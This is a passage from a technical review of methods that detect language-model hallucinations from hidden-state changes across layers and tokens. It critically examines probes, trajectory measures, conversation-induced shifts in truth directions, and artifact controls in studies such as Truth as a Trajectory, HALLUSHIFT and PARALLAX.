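| Layer 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Layer transition | 2 | 4 | |

The layer transition is 2 larger for the year than for the comma, and the token transition is 2 larger at layer 1 than at layer 0. These two increases are always equal. Writing d(t,k) for the layer transition h(t,k+1) − h(t,k) and adding up the layers gives

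$$h(t+1,l)-h(t,l) = [h(t+1,0)-h(t,0)] + \sum_{k=0}^{l-1}[d(t+1,k)-d(t,k)]$$

The first bracket is the difference between two input embeddings, which depends only on the two words. A detector that receives every layer transition of every token can therefore recover the rest of each token transition, but one that averages over tokens or uses only one token cannot.

Research on depth could in principle support the onset claim, but it would have to measure layer transitions token by token and show that they differ between an onset and a true token of the same kind.

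### Truth as a Trajectory

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) used the representations of every token at every layer. They appended each candidate answer to a question, ran the combined text through a language model, and tried to identify the correct candidate from the changes between layers. The benchmarks covered school science, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning.

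They first tried simple measures borrowed from the physics of motion, with depth in place of time. If d(l) is one token's transition at layer l, the main measures are

$$v_l = \lVert d_l\rVert, \qquad a_l = v_l - v_{l-1}, \qquad \kappa_l = \frac{d_l\cdot d_{l-1}}{\lVert d_l\rVert\,\lVert d_{l-1}\rVert}$$

Velocity v is the length of a layer transition, acceleration a is the change in that length, and directional curvature κ is the cosine of the angle between successive transitions. Suppose a state moves by (1, 0) at one layer and by (0, 1) at the next. The velocity is 1 both times, so the acceleration is 0 despite the right-angled turn. The directional curvature is also 0, whereas a straight path would have a value of 1. A higher κ therefore means a straighter path, although the paper describes high values as more abrupt changes of direction. A second version, kinematic curvature, divides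 the length of the difference between successive transitions by the squared velocity. It increases with sharper turns, and is 1.41 in this example and 0 for the straight path.

Velocity worked best, but no measure was consistently as accurate as the language model's own choices. The test was generous, because Damirchi and colleagues already knew the correct answers when they looked for rules. Results for Qwen2.5-14B were even less regular than those for Llama-3.1-8B. Results got worse when they used only the answer's tokens, only the last token, or an average over tokens.

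Their main method trains an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to learn the pattern. The LSTM reads all the layer transitions of the first token from bottom to top, then those of the second token, and so on. A text of 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers gives 3,200 vectors. After reading them, the LSTM outputs a probability that the answer is correct.

If the LSTM has learned something general about correct answers, it should also work on benchmarks it hasn't trained on. These are the average accuracies on such benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, after training on one of three sets of science questions:

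| What the classifier reads | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer transitions, full grid | 79.31 | 76.34 | 76.83 |
| Hidden states, full grid | 83.62 | 76.55 | 69.85 |
| Layer transitions of the last token only | 73.68 | 76.08 | not reported |
| Layer transitions, full grid, order removed | 73.17 | 72.75 | 72.70 |
| Layer transitions at the middle layer only, across tokens | 70.41 | 70.78 | not reported |
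| Last token's state at the middle layer (linear probe) | 70.49 | 71.00 | 65.11 |

The full version beat the linear probe by between 0.8 and 11.7 points on all eight training sets in the study. A poor choice of layer for the probe doesn't explain the gap, since the best layer would have raised the probe's overall average by only about 1 to 2 points for these three training sets.

However, one result inflates the lead. The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. This is surprising, because training on BoolQ would normally help more. BoolQ accounts for 5.2 points of the 8.8-point lead over the linear probe. Without it, the classifier averages 76.8% and the linear probe 72.6%.

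The variant that reads one layer across all the tokens is the most relevant to token-to-token change. It did no better than the linear probe on unfamiliar tasks, even though it had the whole text in order and a much larger network. Reading one token across all the layers worked better. This variant came within 0.3 points of the full grid after training on ARC-Easy, so the other tokens added almost nothing, but they added 5.6 points after training on ARC-Challenge.

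Order also seems to matter, but the test doesn't show whether the order of tokens, the order of layers, or both are responsible. The version that ignores order passes each layer transition through the same small network and averages the results. This discards both orders at once, including whether an update came from layer 5 or layer 25. Shuffling the tokens while keeping each token's layers in order would separate the two effects.

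The comparison with hidden states is the most direct test of whether subtraction helps. Subtraction lowered the score by 4.3 points after training on ARC-Challenge, made almost no difference after training on ARC-Easy, and raised it by 7.0 points after training on OpenBookQA. Averaged over the three, layer transitions scored 77.5% and hidden states 76.7%. OpenBookQA's prompts begin with a relevant fact, and Damirchi and colleagues suspect that a classifier trained on the raw states learns to rely on this fact. Subtraction can cancel such a clue, though it can't add linear information. In a similar test on toxic language, subtraction improved accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset by 0.4 to 2.2 points in three of four models and reduced it by 1.2 points in the fourth.

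None of the variants takes h(t+1, l) − h(t, l) as input. The full grid contains this information indirectly, but the LSTM reads the comma's state at layer 20 and the year's state at the same layer 32 steps apart. The answers were also teacher-forced, and each had a single label. Damirchi and colleagues leave the model's own reasoning and the task of finding where an answer goes wrong to future work. The results support the state claim on supplied answers but give little reason to expect a signal in token transitions.

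### Scores averaged over a whole answer

Three other methods do use answers that the model generated, but they average over tokens. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, try to measure whether attention or the feed-forward network dominates each update. They project the layer transition of token i, written Δh(i), onto the state of every token j in the context:

$$p_{i,j} = \frac{\Delta h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

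A softmax turns these projections into proportions. The ICR score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much these proportions differ from the token's attention to the same context. For example, if 90% of a token's attention is on "Ford" and 10% is on "born", an update with the same proportions scores 0, and an update with the proportions reversed scores 0.53 bits. The maximum score is 1 bit. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention mainly drives the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network adds new content.

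That interpretation is uncertain because attention multiplies the states of earlier tokens by learned weights, which can change their direction. An update that comes entirely from attention could therefore have a high score. The score may still be useful for detection even if the interpretation is wrong.

The ICR Probe averages the score over all tokens and passes the resulting number for each layer to a small network with fewer than 16,000 weights. It had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, with values from 0.73 to 0.84. SAPLMA, the last-token classifier from the comparison in *HD-NDEs*, did better on trivia questions for two of the three models. Across all 12 combinations, the ICR Probe scored an average of 2.5 points higher than SAPLMA. One number per layer, in place of thousands, therefore still carries some information about hallucination, but the average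 can't show which token went wrong.

Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT*, start from an observation very close to factual drift. They write that models deviate from the facts in small parts of a response and eventually shift toward misinformation. Yet the shifts they measure in the hidden states run through the layers. For each token, they compare layer l with layer l + r:

$$W\big(\mu(t,l),\,\mu(t,l+r)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos\big(h(t,l),\,h(t,l+r)\big)$$

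The distribution μ is the softmax of the hidden state. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The method also calculates these quantities for the attention outputs, averages everything over the answer's tokens, and adds several features of the output probabilities. One of these features is the average change in the highest output probability between neighbouring tokens, which describes the model's confidence rather than its hidden states.

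For Llama-2-7B's answers to TruthfulQA, the published AUROCs are:

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between layers | 0.809 |
| Wasserstein distance between layers | 0.815 |
| Both layer features | 0.846 |
| Wasserstein distance and output probabilities | 0.885 |
| All features | 0.899 |

Adding output probabilities to the two layer features improved the result by 5.4 points. The table doesn't include a result for the probabilities alone, so it doesn't show how much the layer features add to them. Comparing layers two apart gave the best result, 1.6 points above comparing adjacent layers. But that difference could easily be chance, because the test set was only a quarter of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, or about 204.

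Dasgupta and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.992 for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, ten points higher than for Llama-2-7B. Near-perfect separation on open questions is a reason to check whether the method relies on shortcuts. Later work retested it under stricter controls.

The third method needs no training labels. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, select the key tokens K(l) at each layer, which are the ones that receive the most attention from the answer's last token. They average the states of these tokens and measure how far the average moves between layers:

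$$\bar h_l = \frac{1}{|K_l|}\sum_{t\in K_l} h(t,l), \qquad \text{Drift} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\lVert \bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l\rVert$$

This score can reflect differences between tokens as well as between layers, because the key tokens can change from layer to layer. If the only key token is "Ford" at layer 5 and "1943" at layer 6, the score partly measures the distance between those two words. A second score, dispersion, measures how widely the answer's token states spread around their centre at each layer, regardless of the tokens' order.

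On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's hallucinated answers, meaning those that didn't match the reference, had lower drift (AUROC 0.76) and lower dispersion (AUROC 0.74). For four other models on the same problems, the equally weighted sum of the two scores had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.74. On reading comprehension questions, the sum's AUROC ranged from 0.61 for a Qwen model to 0.98 for a Llama model with extra reasoning training, so its usefulness depends heavily on the model.

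### Direction and size at the answer token

*Truth as a Trajectory* found that velocity alone was unreliable. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* suggests a reason, which is that a wrong answer may change the direction of a movement without changing its length. The study gave models 300 questions with a correct and an incorrect answer of one token each, such as 911 and 999 for the number to dial for an ambulance in the US. It measured

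$$d^{\pm}(l) = h^{\pm}(l) - h^{q}(l)$$

where h^q is the state at the end of the question, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the states after the correct and incorrect answer. The paper follows this difference through all the layers, but the difference itself is between successive tokens at the same layer. It is therefore a token transition.

In three models, the average ratio of the two transitions' lengths stayed between 0.97 and 1.02 at every depth reported. Their directions differed much more. Halfway through Mistral-7B, the average cosine between the two transitions was 0.65, an angle of about 49 degrees. Two transitions of length 1 that start from the same point at that angle end 0.84 apart.

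Individual ratios may vary even when their average is near 1, since 0.5 and 1.5 also average to 1. The result differs from Yu and colleagues' finding of larger token-to-token changes at hallucinated object words. Their models generated the words while describing images, whereas these models read answers the experimenter supplied. Hallucinated words may appear more often where the text is already changing more, such as when a description turns to a new object. Matching the preceding text removes that effect.

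The difference in direction could reflect the fact that "911" and "999" are different tokens, rather than that one answer is true and the other false. To test for this, the study included 52 neutral questions, where the choice between the two answers doesn't depend on factual knowledge. In Llama-2-13B, the similarity between the two answers' hidden states fell to 0.59 for neutral questions and 0.49 for questions that required a specific fact. The neutral questions therefore produced about four-fifths as much separation as the factual ones. The remaining difference was statistically significant but small.

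At layer 0, the average cosine between the correct and incorrect transitions is 1.00 in all three models. This is unexpected because layer 0 holds the input embeddings, which should differ if the two answers are different tokens. The two texts may have ended in the same token, for example because the tokenizer split the answers into several pieces. The cause needs to be found before anyone relies on the exact angles.

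The paper's other main claim is that models actively suppress the correct answer. It decodes each hidden state with the model's output weights and calculates the relative probability of the correct token against the incorrect one. This fell to 0.08 in the two larger models after the wrong answer, but rose to between 0.77 and 0.90 after the correct one. The results are nearly symmetrical, so the simplest explanation is that a hidden state gives a higher probability to whichever token the model has just read.

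### Whether false answers move more or less

Papers disagree about whether representations move more or less from layer to layer when a model hallucinates. For example, Ding and colleagues find less movement in hallucinated answers, while *The Geometry of Truth* predicts that hallucinated content will follow an oscillating path.

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B for the same fact in several wordings and kept cases where it answered some correctly and others incorrectly. They decoded the last prompt token's state at each layer to see when the answer's first token became probable. Its probability rose steeply in the middle to late layers when the answer was correct, but rarely when it was incorrect. A classifier that used these curves to tell correct answers from incorrect ones was 88% accurate.

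The results side by side are:

| Study | What changes through the layers | Source of the answers | Finding for false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Average state of the key tokens | Generated | Less movement |
| Jiang and colleagues | Probability of the answer's first token | Generated | Less abrupt rise |
| Damirchi and colleagues | Path drawn in a projection | Supplied | Sharper deviations |

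The last row comes from an illustration whose projection, according to Damirchi and colleagues, was trained with the labels and amplifies the separation. In 4,096 dimensions, a projection trained this way can separate a few dozen examples even if they are pure noise. The simple measures that Damirchi and colleagues took without the projection showed no consistent pattern, so the evidence for sharper deviations is weak.

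The metrics also measure different things, so the same hallucinated answers could show both less movement and sharper deviations. For example, a path with steps of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is shorter than one with two steps of (3, 0), but it turns more sharply.

The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion about timing, even within one study. Jiang and colleagues decoded the states in two ways. With the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights directly, incorrect tokens became visible only in the last two layers. With the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction at each layer, the model already seemed to predict them in the earliest layers. But the outputs counted as incorrect included replies such as "not clear from the provided biographical information", and in a manual check of about 200 errors, only around half named a wrong entity. An early prediction of a common word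 such as "not" may therefore have little to do with inventing a fact.

Pooling could reverse the sign as well. Suppose each token's layer transition consists of a part that all the tokens share, with length s, and an individual part with length n in an unrelated direction. The typical length of one token's transition is √(s² + n²). Averaging K tokens before measuring the length, as Ding and colleagues do, shrinks the individual parts and gives √(s² + n²/K). With 20 key tokens, the results could be:

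| Answer | s | n | Length for one token | Length after averaging 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.5 | 3 | 3.35 | 1.64 |
| False | 1 | 4 | 4.12 | 1.34 |

The false answer moves more if we measure tokens one by one and less if we average them first. The score also depends on length, because Ding and colleagues select a fixed percentage of tokens, so a longer answer has more key tokens. With s = 1 and n = 3, going from 10 key tokens to 40 lowers the score from 1.38 to 1.11 even though no token behaves differently. If wrong solutions to maths problems tend to be longer, some of their lower drift could come from their length.

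This example shows only that pooling can matter. Ding and colleagues' tables contain better evidence about the task and the model, because they include an older method, Chain-of-Embedding, which averages the states of all the output tokens and scores how the average changes in length and direction. One version of it, CoE-R, had these AUROCs:

| Model | GSM8K, school maths | TheoremQA, university-level theorems |
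|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.63 |

On GSM8K, the method ranked Qwen's answers backwards, tending to give hallucinated answers the scores it was meant to give correct ones. With 1,318 problems, this is unlikely to be chance. The pooling and the metric are the same throughout the table, so they can't explain the reversal. The direction of the ranking changed between models on the same problems and between tasks for the same model.

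Differences in pooling and metric are therefore enough to make the published findings compatible, but they aren't the whole explanation. A rule such as "hallucinated answers move less through the layers" needs testing for each model and task. Findings about changes between tokens also seem to disagree. If hallucinated answers have more tightly clustered states, as the dispersion score suggests, the steps between their tokens should tend to be shorter, but Yu and colleagues found longer steps at the hallucinated words. An answer could have short steps on average and a long one at the error, but only measurements at individual tokens could show this.

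### A method that uses both directions

Badu combines the two kinds of change in *Prediction of Prediction*. At each token, his detector calculates the cosine distance between every pair of adjacent layers, which gives a list u(t). It also merges the states from all the layers into one fused state z(t). A small network then reads

$$x(t) = [\,z(t),\;u(t),\;z(t)-z(t-1)\,]$$

The last part, z(t) − z(t−1), is a token transition, although it concerns the fused state and not a single layer. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.755 on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.672 for static features alone and 0.701 for transition features alone. None of the ablations removes z(t) − z(t−1) by itself.

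The detector scores individual tokens. Badu reports that its score crossed the alarm threshold within about 1.2 tokens of the start of an error on average, and that 71.8% of the tokens it flagged belonged to a hallucinated name or other entity. These results are promising for locating where an error starts, but they come only from Badu's own tests. The network also received the current fused state along with the change from the previous token, z(t) − z(t−1), so an invented name could have triggered the alarm through the current state alone. Retraining the detector without z(t) − z(t−1) and measuring the same delay would show whether the change between tokens helps it find the error.

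## Experiments that alter the context or the internal states

Most of the studies so far compare true text with false text, and the two may also differ in topic, wording or difficulty. If an experimenter changes only one thing, any difference in the results comes from that change. For example, if a model answers a question correctly when the question appears alone but wrongly when an extra paragraph precedes it, the paragraph caused the error. Editing a hidden state also tests whether that state affects what the model writes.

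### Drift within an answer and drift over a conversation

Experiments that alter the context usually study a slower change than the slip in Harrison Ford's biography. That slip happens between neighbouring tokens of one answer, all of which the model generated. A conversation also contains a user's messages, and the experimenter asks the same question at several points to see whether the response changes. If C(k) is the conversation up to turn k and a is the answer token, the change in the hidden state at a given layer is

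$$h(a\mid C_k)-h(a\mid C_0)$$

where C(0) is an empty conversation. This is neither a token transition nor a layer transition. The token and the layer are the same in both states and only the preceding text differs, so the change doesn't include a change of word. It does include the effect of length, because a longer text moves the answer to a later position and gives attention more tokens to cover, whether or not the text is misleading. A fair comparison therefore needs true or neutral text of the same length.

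### Sixteen rounds of added context

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, added snippets of text to TruthfulQA questions in 15 steps, giving 16 rounds including the bare question. GPT-4o wrote the snippets, and people checked and edited them. One series contained mostly accurate text on the question's topic, with a few plausible errors. The paper calls the other series "irrelevant" but describes it first as misleading content meant to cause hallucinations and later as true information unrelated to the question. Six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered in every round.

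With irrelevant snippets, the reported hallucination rate reached 100% in all six models by round 5. With relevant ones it rose more slowly, for example from 78% to about 90% in the smallest Llama model. To measure drift, Wei and colleagues took the cosine distance between the final hidden state in each round and the one for the bare question. They report that this distance grows along with hallucination and levels off after five to seven rounds, but many of their own numbers don't fit:

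| Model and series | Rounds | Distance from the bare question | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, relevant | 1 → 15 | 0.27 → 0.34 | 78% → 90% |
| Falcon3-7B, relevant | 1 → 15 | 0.34 → 0.31 | 82% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, irrelevant | 1 → 15 | 0.29 → 0.27 | 94% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, irrelevant | 1 → 9 | 0.14 → 0.06 | 90% → 100% |

The hallucination rate rose in all four cases, but the distance rose in only one and more than halved in another.

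Wei and colleagues also compared the model's attention in each round with its attention to the bare question. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two settled at about 0.69 and the rank correlation at about 0. They call this "attention-locking" and claim that hallucinations then resist correction, though they describe no attempt to correct the models.

A divergence of 0.69 is the maximum, ln 2, and length alone can bring the divergence close to it. If a model spreads its attention evenly over a question of 20 tokens and later evenly over 400 tokens, the divergence is 0.59. For 4,000 tokens, it is 0.68. The real models were already at 0.67 or 0.68 in round 1. In round 3 of the relevant series, the rank correlations were −0.0368 for both Qwen models, −0.0371 for both Falcon models and −0.0390 for both Llama models. Models in the same family split text into tokens the same way, so the rank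 correlations also seem to depend on the number of tokens and hardly at all on what each model attends to.

Even the hallucination rate is doubtful. An answer counts as hallucinated if it fails any of three automatic tests, and it fails one of them if it contains any name or number absent from the reference answers. The overlap in wording between Falcon3-7B's answers and the references fell from 0.120 to 0.018 over the rounds, roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of added text. In rounds 9 and 15, at least five of the six models also had the same score for similarity of meaning, to four decimal places. Different models are unlikely to write answers that score so alike, so the scored text may have included the snippets, which all the models shared. If so, some answers were counted as hallucinated because of names and numbers in the snippets.

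The experiment also lacks a series of true text on the question's topic with the same length. If the irrelevant snippets were true, as they are in one of the two descriptions, then true text was enough to bring every model to 100%, so false content wasn't necessary. The results therefore give little support to the idea that drift in the hidden states causes hallucination.

### Conversations that reverse a truth direction

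Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, using basic yes-or-no questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The model read each question once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and the probe scored the hidden state at the answer word. Each word was the true answer to half of the questions, so the probe couldn't succeed only by recognising "Yes".

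If φ is the probe's score, the result for a set of questions is the margin

$$\text{margin} = \sum_q [\varphi(q,\text{true answer})-\varphi(q,\text{false answer})]$$

A true answer that scores +2 and a false one that scores −1 add 3 to the margin. If the scores are reversed, they subtract 3.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The margin became negative, meaning the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one. To rule this out, they trained a new probe on data that also included opposite-day versions of the questions, so that it had to separate true from false answers in both settings.

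They then used the new probe on two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a role play, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

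| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The general questions provide the control that *Shadows in the Attention* lacks. They follow the same text as the questions about the topic, so text length alone can't explain why only the results for the topic questions reversed. The probe's direction also still separated true from false answers on other subjects.

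Further tests suggest that the reversal depends on the role the model plays:

- Gemma took part in a new version of the consciousness conversation, with the user's side repeated as closely as possible. The result resembled the one for the scripted version, so the model doesn't need to have generated the text itself.
- In a scripted debate between two copies of a language model, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.
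- A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin. A story about a conscious language model changed it somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.
- After the chakra conversation, the user asked the model to review its answers, and a scripted reply criticised them. The margin moved a long way back towards the true answers but did not become positive.

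The debate and the review show that these shifts can reverse within a single exchange, so they don't behave like a basin that a state can't leave. The stories show that false content in the context isn't enough by itself to cause a shift. False sentences did make a right answer less probable in the Llama-3-8B test by Ravfogel and colleagues, but those sentences were plain assertions with no sign that they were fiction, which may explain the apparent conflict.

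The reversal was also weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, and one with 4 billion showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and some of the consciousness questions, such as whether the model experiences qualia, have disputed answers. The chakra questions are less ambiguous, so their reversal is stronger evidence.

### What a probe trained at the start can misread

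A probe that someone trains on short texts and then leaves unchanged can fail later in two ways. Suppose it calls an answer true if the score is above 0:

| Situation | Score of the true answer | Score of the false answer | What the probe gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | +2 | −1 | Nothing |
| Every score falls by 2.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | The true answer |
| The scores are reversed | −1 | +2 | Both answers |

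When every score falls by the same amount, the margin is still 3 and only the threshold is wrong. The consciousness conversation caused some of this general fall as well as the reversal. A detector of token transitions could still work despite the general fall, because subtraction cancels any shift that neighbouring tokens share, but subtraction doesn't correct a reversal. If the token before the answer scores 0, the step into the false answer changes from −1 to +2, so the detector would classify a step into error as a step towards truth.

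*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found a related failure in probes for a different property, whether a request leaves out information the model needs. In 74% to 98% of conversations, a probe trained on single messages classified the request as complete one to two turns too early. Probes trained on conversations reached AUROCs of about 0.93, so the states did contain information about whether the request was complete. However, a classifier given only the user's words reached 0.91.

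In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) used a probe trained to predict whether a model's first answer to a factual question was correct. The probe read the last layer's states, averaged over the tokens of a short answer. Tran then applied the same probe, without retraining, after a second message in which the user asked again, agreed or objected, sometimes naming another answer.

Qwen2.5-7B first answered 81 of 200 trivia questions incorrectly. Asking again corrected none of these answers, while telling the model that it was wrong and naming the right answer corrected 65. An objection that named no alternative corrected 12 but changed 71 of the 119 right answers to wrong ones.

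When the user only asked again, the probe's score for the 81 wrong answers rose by an average of 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions the probe had not seen in training, the rise was 0.32. Asking again provides no evidence about the question, so a measure of truth should not rise for answers that are still wrong. In the 67 cases where the model repeated its answer exactly, the score rose by 0.40. A change of wording can't explain that rise, so the remaining explanation is the longer context, which includes the model's own earlier answer. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer and fell when the user persuaded it to abandon a right one. Tran concludes that for this model the probe follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true.

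Other measures of confidence changed differently. These are AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers, before and after the user argued for a wrong alternative:

| Measure | First answer | After the user's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged probe, new questions | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its answer | 0.85 | 0.86 |
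| Confidence the model states | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The third measure worked as well as before, so the answers had not simply become harder to judge. A model can therefore still distinguish right from wrong answers even when one probe no longer can.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond one model. On new questions, Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise for wrong answers (0.20 after asking again), while the average change was close to zero for Qwen2-7B and negative for Mistral and Phi-4. Neither of the two hypotheses Tran registered in advance passed its test, and Tran found the pattern in the probe by exploring the data afterwards.

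Asking Qwen again up to the fifth turn corrected 2 of the 81 errors, and starting a new chat corrected none. The new chat is limited evidence that the errors persist, because the model always chose the most probable token and would normally give the same answer to the same prompt. It does show that the model made these errors from the start, so they aren't examples of drift over a conversation.

### Editing a hidden state

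Lampinen and colleagues also changed hidden states directly. They found a direction at the token before the answer that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes", and moved the states along it. With no earlier conversation, this made "Yes" more likely. It also did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made "No" more likely. A direction that controls a model's answers in a short test may therefore have the opposite effect later in a conversation.

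This doesn't show that the reversed truth direction causes the model's false answers. The intervention used the state before the answer, while the margin comes from the state at the answer, when the model has already read "Yes" or "No".

Akarlar copied states between correct and hallucinated runs within an answer, which is closer to factual drift. The answers changed, which shows that the state matters. The experiment can't show whether the transition between tokens matters separately, because replacing the state h(t, l) changes the transition into token t by exactly the same amount.

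Adding the same vector to two neighbouring states changes both states but not the transition between them, so it would separate the effect of the states from the effect of the transition. If the answer still changed, the transition at that layer could not be the cause.

### Choosing tokens with an internal signal

*Look Before You Leap* uses an internal signal to prevent errors while a model writes. The method relies on a group of seven feed-forward networks in the middle or later layers, which contribute most to factual answers. For each candidate token v, it compares the token's normal probability with its probability when these networks are switched off:

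$$\delta_t(v)=\log p(v\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{off}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If "Finland" has a probability of 60% normally and 1% without the networks, δ is log 60, or about 4.1. δ is available for every candidate token before the model chooses one, so a decoder can use it to avoid a token.

The more frequent spikes at hallucinated tokens, mentioned earlier, may be partly due to the types of words in the hallucinated spans. The paper compared these spans with all other tokens in the same answers, including function words.

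The decoding rule treats a moderate signal as a good sign and a very high one as a warning:

$$\text{score}(v)=\log p(v)-0.5\,\max(0,\delta_t(v)-3)+0.3\,\mathbf{1}[0.5\le\delta_t(v)<3]$$

A token gets a bonus of 0.3 if the networks make it between about 1.6 and 20 times more probable, and a growing penalty above that range. Beam search then keeps the five continuations with the highest total scores. In one example from the paper, a model wrongly names Finland instead of Estonia as the country in northern Europe with the best school test results. If "Finland" has a probability of 0.5 and a signal of 5, and "Estonia" has a probability of 0.3 and a signal of 2, the scores are −0.69 − 1.00 = −1.69 for Finland and −1.20 + 0.30 = −0.90 for Estonia, so the decoder ranks Estonia higher.

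Switching off the networks at every step would roughly double the computing time, so a small network learns to estimate the signal from one hidden state and the candidate's embedding. Compared with ordinary beam search, the percentages changed as follows:

| Model | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | Informative answers, TruthfulQA | Supported facts in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.6 → 62.0 | 71.3 → 78.2 | 44.9 → 67.2 |
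| Mistral-7B | 66.9 → 67.6 | 63.2 → 65.3 | 48.2 → 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.5 → 66.4 | 62.7 → 62.8 | 41.4 → 40.8 |

The only large gain in accuracy is for Llama's biographies. On TruthfulQA, Llama's answers became more informative but slightly less truthful.

A smaller test suggests that most of the gain in biographies may not come from the signal. On 100 examples, the paper's decoder produced 57.8% supported facts with the penalty and bonus set to zero and 61.6% with both switched on. The gain was 3.8 points, compared with 22.3 in the main comparison, although the examples differed. Results also varied between two runs of the full method on the same kind of test, which scored 52.8 and 48.2 on TruthfulQA's combined measure of truth and information, compared with 43.6 without the signal.

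The estimated signal also worked slightly better than the real one on the combined measure in all three models. With Mistral, always taking the most probable token gave 66.3% truthful answers. Using the real signal lowered that share to 60.2%, while using the estimate raised it to 67.6%. If the real signal made answers truthful, replacing it with an imperfect estimate should not have helped.

Switching off the networks lowers a token's probability, so the signal is causal in a narrow sense. This result doesn't show that the networks cause errors, since true names depend on them too. The decoding rule changes which candidate the decoder selects but never edits a hidden state, so its gains show at most that the signal is useful for choosing tokens. Establishing even that would require a comparison with penalties of the same size on randomly chosen candidates of similar probability, which the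 paper's ablations don't include. One could test whether the networks cause errors by weakening them only at a spike and checking whether the model then outputs the true name more often.

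## Tests for artifacts and generalisation

A detector can get a high AUROC because of a flaw in its dataset. If true and false answers differ in wording, length or source, a classifier can learn that difference without finding any sign of hallucination in the hidden states. In the May 2026 preprint *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried to measure how much of the field's reported success comes from such flaws. They ran 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, then ran a smaller comparison on eleven other open models. The twelve models have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

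### When the prompt contains the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu divide the datasets into teacher-forced and live-generated ones. They call a dataset teacher-forced if the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, which is a narrower condition than the model merely reading the text. This group consists of HaluEval, TruthfulQA, the medical question set MedHallu and a set of legal questions. In the live-generated datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the prompt contains neither answer, and the labels come from a later check of freely written text.

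To find out how much the wording alone reveals, they built a text control that never accesses the language model. It represents each answer by its word frequencies, giving less weight to common words (a method called TF-IDF), and calculates

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(\text{hallucinated answer}),\ \text{tfidf}(\text{reference answer})\big)$$

On HaluEval, the control reached an AUROC of 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that a detector with a similar score on HaluEval may only be recognising phrasing, even if it reads hidden states.

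The formula can't fully describe the control, because it scores a pair of answers rather than a single answer. With equal word weights, "born in 1942" and "born in 1943" have a similarity of 2/3, so both get the same score. On a dataset that contains both answers to every question, the formula's AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The control may instead have compared each answer with the reference. A correct answer would then match the reference perfectly, and the 0.98 would reflect only the control's access to the correct answers.

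A second run of DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed, gives better evidence. The probe scored 0.96 on the original HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model generated its own answers. The second run removed the answers from the prompt, but it also replaced false answers written by ChatGPT with the model's own errors, which may be harder to recognise. Whatever caused the drop, the 0.96 is weak evidence that DRIFT can detect errors a model makes by itself.

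Results in the HALLUSHIFT paper also suggest that HaluEval is too easy. Dasgupta and colleagues report 99% accuracy on its summaries, and a rival method reached 98% using only another model's token probabilities. Cherukuri and Varshney's distance measure was close to chance on HaluEval summaries in some models, so a trained classifier seems to detect something in the summaries that has little to do with their proposed basins.

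### Layer differences compared with the states themselves

DRIFT (unrelated to the question-reading method of the same name by Bhatnagar and colleagues) averages the hidden states of an answer's tokens at each of four layers, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth. For each of the six pairs of layers, it computes the difference between the two averages, the length of that difference and the cosine between the averages. For Llama-3.3-70B this gives 49,164 numbers, which a linear classifier turns into a probability of hallucination.

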